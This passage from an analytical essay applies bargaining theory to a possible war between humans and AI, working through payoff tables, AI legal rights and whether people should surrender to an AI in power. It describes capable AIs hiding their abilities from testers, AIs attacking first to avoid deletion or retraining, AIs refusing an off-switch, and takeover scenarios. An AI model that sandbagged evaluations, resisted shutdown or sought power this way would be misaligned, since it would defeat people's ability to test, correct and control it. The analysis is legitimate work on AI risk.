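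Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these were ordinary security failures. The models at Hugging Face were looking for test answers rather than power, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the break-in proves that AI wants to rule. But the break-in also shows that an AI can cross a boundary people have set without being hostile to them. The "normal technology" view is more convincing about how slowly AI spreads through the economy than about how well people could control much more capable systems.

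### Why war happens when a deal would be better

If there is an adversary, the bargaining model of war seems at first to offer hope. Suppose A and B are disputing resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, but the fighting destroys a share d of the total. On average, A gets p(1 − d) from war and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the 1 they could divide peacefully. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side gets an average of 0.4 from war, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

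A deal may be impossible if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose winning a war would be worth 0.8 of what is at stake, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no deal can give both sides that much. They could compare their strengths to see who is right, but both have a reason to bluff, and some strengths are useful only while they are secret. For example, a side that reveals a hidden way into the enemy's computers gives the enemy a chance to close it.

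The other main obstacle to a deal is that the stronger side could break it later, as the Finns feared Stalin would. The weaker side may therefore refuse even if both sides agree on the odds.

### Goldstein's application to AI

Goldstein argues that both obstacles would be unusually serious between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. The odds of winning would be hard to estimate because no such war has ever happened, a model's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor predictor of whether it would win a war, and biological weapons might not affect software. AI systems also develop their strategies through training rather than step-by-step programming, so even their developers have limited insight into how they will pursue a goal.

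Uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because two sides that are equally unsure may still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people are likely to be overconfident. Someone who thinks AI can never be more than a docile tool will put the chance of human victory at 100% and see no point in negotiating. The prediction about overconfidence is more convincing than the one about different conclusions, since AIs that learned from human writing may reason more like people than Goldstein expects.

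AIs may also have a reason to appear weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to such an AI, and that testers catch an AI that hides its abilities 60% of the time. Hiding then gives the AI an expected benefit of 40, so it gains by hiding if the disadvantages of doing so are smaller than that. As long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, all of them, including those that mean well, will hide their abilities. People would learn nothing from the tests when they most needed to, and catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove it was hostile. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt AI should not depend only on its measured capability.

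Promises would be hard to trust because AI keeps getting more powerful. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this to continue: more data and computing power improve models predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the evidence for sudden jumps in 2023, arguing that many of them result from how researchers score the tests. The dispute matters because, as Goldstein notes, Fearon has argued that rivals may be able to avoid war through bargaining when power shifts smoothly.

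Some deals would themselves shift power. If an AI agreed to have an off-switch, it would then be at people's mercy, and people might be at the AI's mercy if they gave up the switch. The Finns faced a similar problem with the islands Stalin wanted.

Even after a war had started, both sides might want to limit it. Human enemies often do this by stopping at an obvious line, such as a river, a border or the ban on poison gas. Goldstein thinks people and AIs might have no such lines. An AI might have no civilians of its own to protect by sparing human ones, and its data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests, among other things, giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. This would give them something to lose, but also a base.

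### When the stronger side need not bargain

All this assumes that each side can hurt the other. Goldstein accepts that the model does not apply to AI vastly stronger than humanity, any more than it applies to people stepping on anthills.

Mohseni's model helps explain what happens in between. An AI that does not care about people will leave them resources only if it needs their help or wants to avoid damage they could do. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would give up at most 10% of all resources to keep their cooperation. If people could also destroy 8% of its potential output, it might give up as much as 18%. If they need 15% to live as well as they did before AI, they can get it only while they have both kinds of leverage.

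People could reach an agreement with AI, avoid a war and still end up poorer than they are today. Bargaining guarantees the weaker side only what it would have if the talks failed, which may be much less than it had before the stronger side appeared.

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. They disagree about whether its goals could ever be satisfied. An AI that wanted to do as many calculations as possible could always use more land and energy.

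### A worked example of shifting power

Suppose people and an AI divide resources worth 1 now and another 1 later, and both periods matter equally. If they fight now, people win with probability 0.7, and the winner takes everything in both periods. If they fight later, people win with probability 0.05. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

War now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to people. Peace could give them at most all of the resources now and 0.15 later, because the AI could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting later and would accept no less. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.15 to them, which is less than war now.

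| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace without a binding promise, on the best terms for people | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| A binding promise to divide both periods 70:30 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

People would choose war even if the AI gave them everything it had today. Both sides would prefer the promised 70:30 split to war, but the AI would have no reason to keep that promise later, when it could get 0.85 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.3.

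The result depends on the numbers. If people had a 60% chance of winning now, or if their losses from war were 0.3, war would be worth only 1.1 and they would do better to accept the best peace. The example assumes that everyone knows the odds, that the AI will certainly grow stronger and use its strength against people, and that a victory now would be permanent. It also treats humanity as a single side, although people who defeated one company's AI might soon face another's.

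People could also avoid fighting AI that does not exist yet by not building it. In Mohseni's version of the problem, people halt the AI's development instead of going to war, which keeps the existing terms in place. If those terms are 70:30, people get 1.4 over the two periods without the losses of a war. The AI never becomes strong enough to break the agreement, so nobody has to trust its promise. But a halt would give up any benefits stronger AI might have brought, such as the cures Amodei hopes for.

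This favours early prevention by law over force. A law or treaty can stop many companies at once, while an attack on one leaves its competitors running. Force can also speed up what it was meant to prevent. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of striking before a rival grows stronger, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it led Iraq to start a larger, secret weapons programme.

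### Peace through trade and legal rights

Salib, who teaches law, and Goldstein propose a way for people and AIs to make deals they can trust. Under present law an AI is property. Its owner may delete or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong, and the government would support the owner. An AI that understands this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

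| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000.

A legal right not to be deleted would be a weak remedy, because it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off, and the AI would therefore expect people to revoke it. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each side gains 3 units from every trade, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

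AIs would need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed them. Companies already have such rights without being human. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably would not need political rights. They add that the law could punish AIs that owned property, because they would have something to lose.

Trade is better than a surprise attack only if it is very likely to last. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each, and a surprise attack is again the better choice. Discounting future gains by 0.1% per trade has the same effect. At this rate no number of trades would be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed.

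Trade does not remove the danger of mutual fear either. Suppose a long trading relationship is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trading is better only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. That is encouraging, but those groups were not about to stop needing each other, whereas a superior AI might stop needing humans.

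The most serious objection to AI rights is that they could speed up the human loss of power. An AI that owns property can legally save, invest and buy land, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AIs own. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AI were better at everything. AI's time might be so valuable that it would benefit from leaving lesser tasks to people, just as a busy lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist.

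Mohseni answers that being useful is not enough. People's work must be worth at least as much to the AI as the resources they need, and if many people can do the same job, they will bid down its price. Butler's comparison of people to horses is much less comforting given that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

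*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers it runs on. The paper argues that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement because it would also protect them from each other. But an agreement that left people out could protect AIs from each other just as well.

Inalienable rights might also prevent people from switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that ordinary legal rights need not, because courts already balance rights against other interests and could allow a shutdown after a fair procedure. That is a good answer as long as courts can enforce their decisions, but *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people will no longer be able to enforce any such balance once AI surpasses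 them. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. Limited rights to trade might well make war with such AIs less likely, especially if the law also capped how much they could own.

### What surrender would buy

Whether it is worth yielding to an AI already in power depends on how the AI would treat people who yield and people who fight and lose. The table uses invented numbers, with winning worth 100 in each case and resistance having no value in itself and no effect on others.

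| AI in power | Value of yielding | Value of fighting and losing | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Indifferent | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Benevolent | 90 | 80 | 50% |

A hostile AI wants people dead, which would put them in the position of the Warsaw fighters.

An indifferent AI might spare people who kept out of its way, but only until it wanted their land or energy. It would treat them better if it needed their work. An AI that depended on human engineers might even offer terms, as Athens did to Melos. People would then have to ask how long it would need them, since nothing else would make it keep its word.

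Yielding to a benevolent AI would be fairly safe, and so would fighting it, because it would presumably treat the losers well. The break-even chance is high only because people would gain little by winning. But a benevolent AI would have little need to demand surrender. It could give people time to study it and decide whether to trust it with more power, as supporters of a voluntary handover recommend. An AI that insisted on taking power immediately would give people a reason to doubt its benevolence, unless it had to act quickly to prevent some disaster.

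People might not know which kind of AI they faced. If they thought all three equally likely, yielding would be worth about 33 on average and fighting and losing about 27, so the break-even chance would be

(33.3 − 26.7) / (100 − 26.7) ≈ 9%

Against an AI that already controlled armies and power stations, their chance of winning would probably be lower than that, and they should yield unless they valued resistance for its own sake. That value would not need to be large, since they should fight whatever the odds if it were more than about 7.
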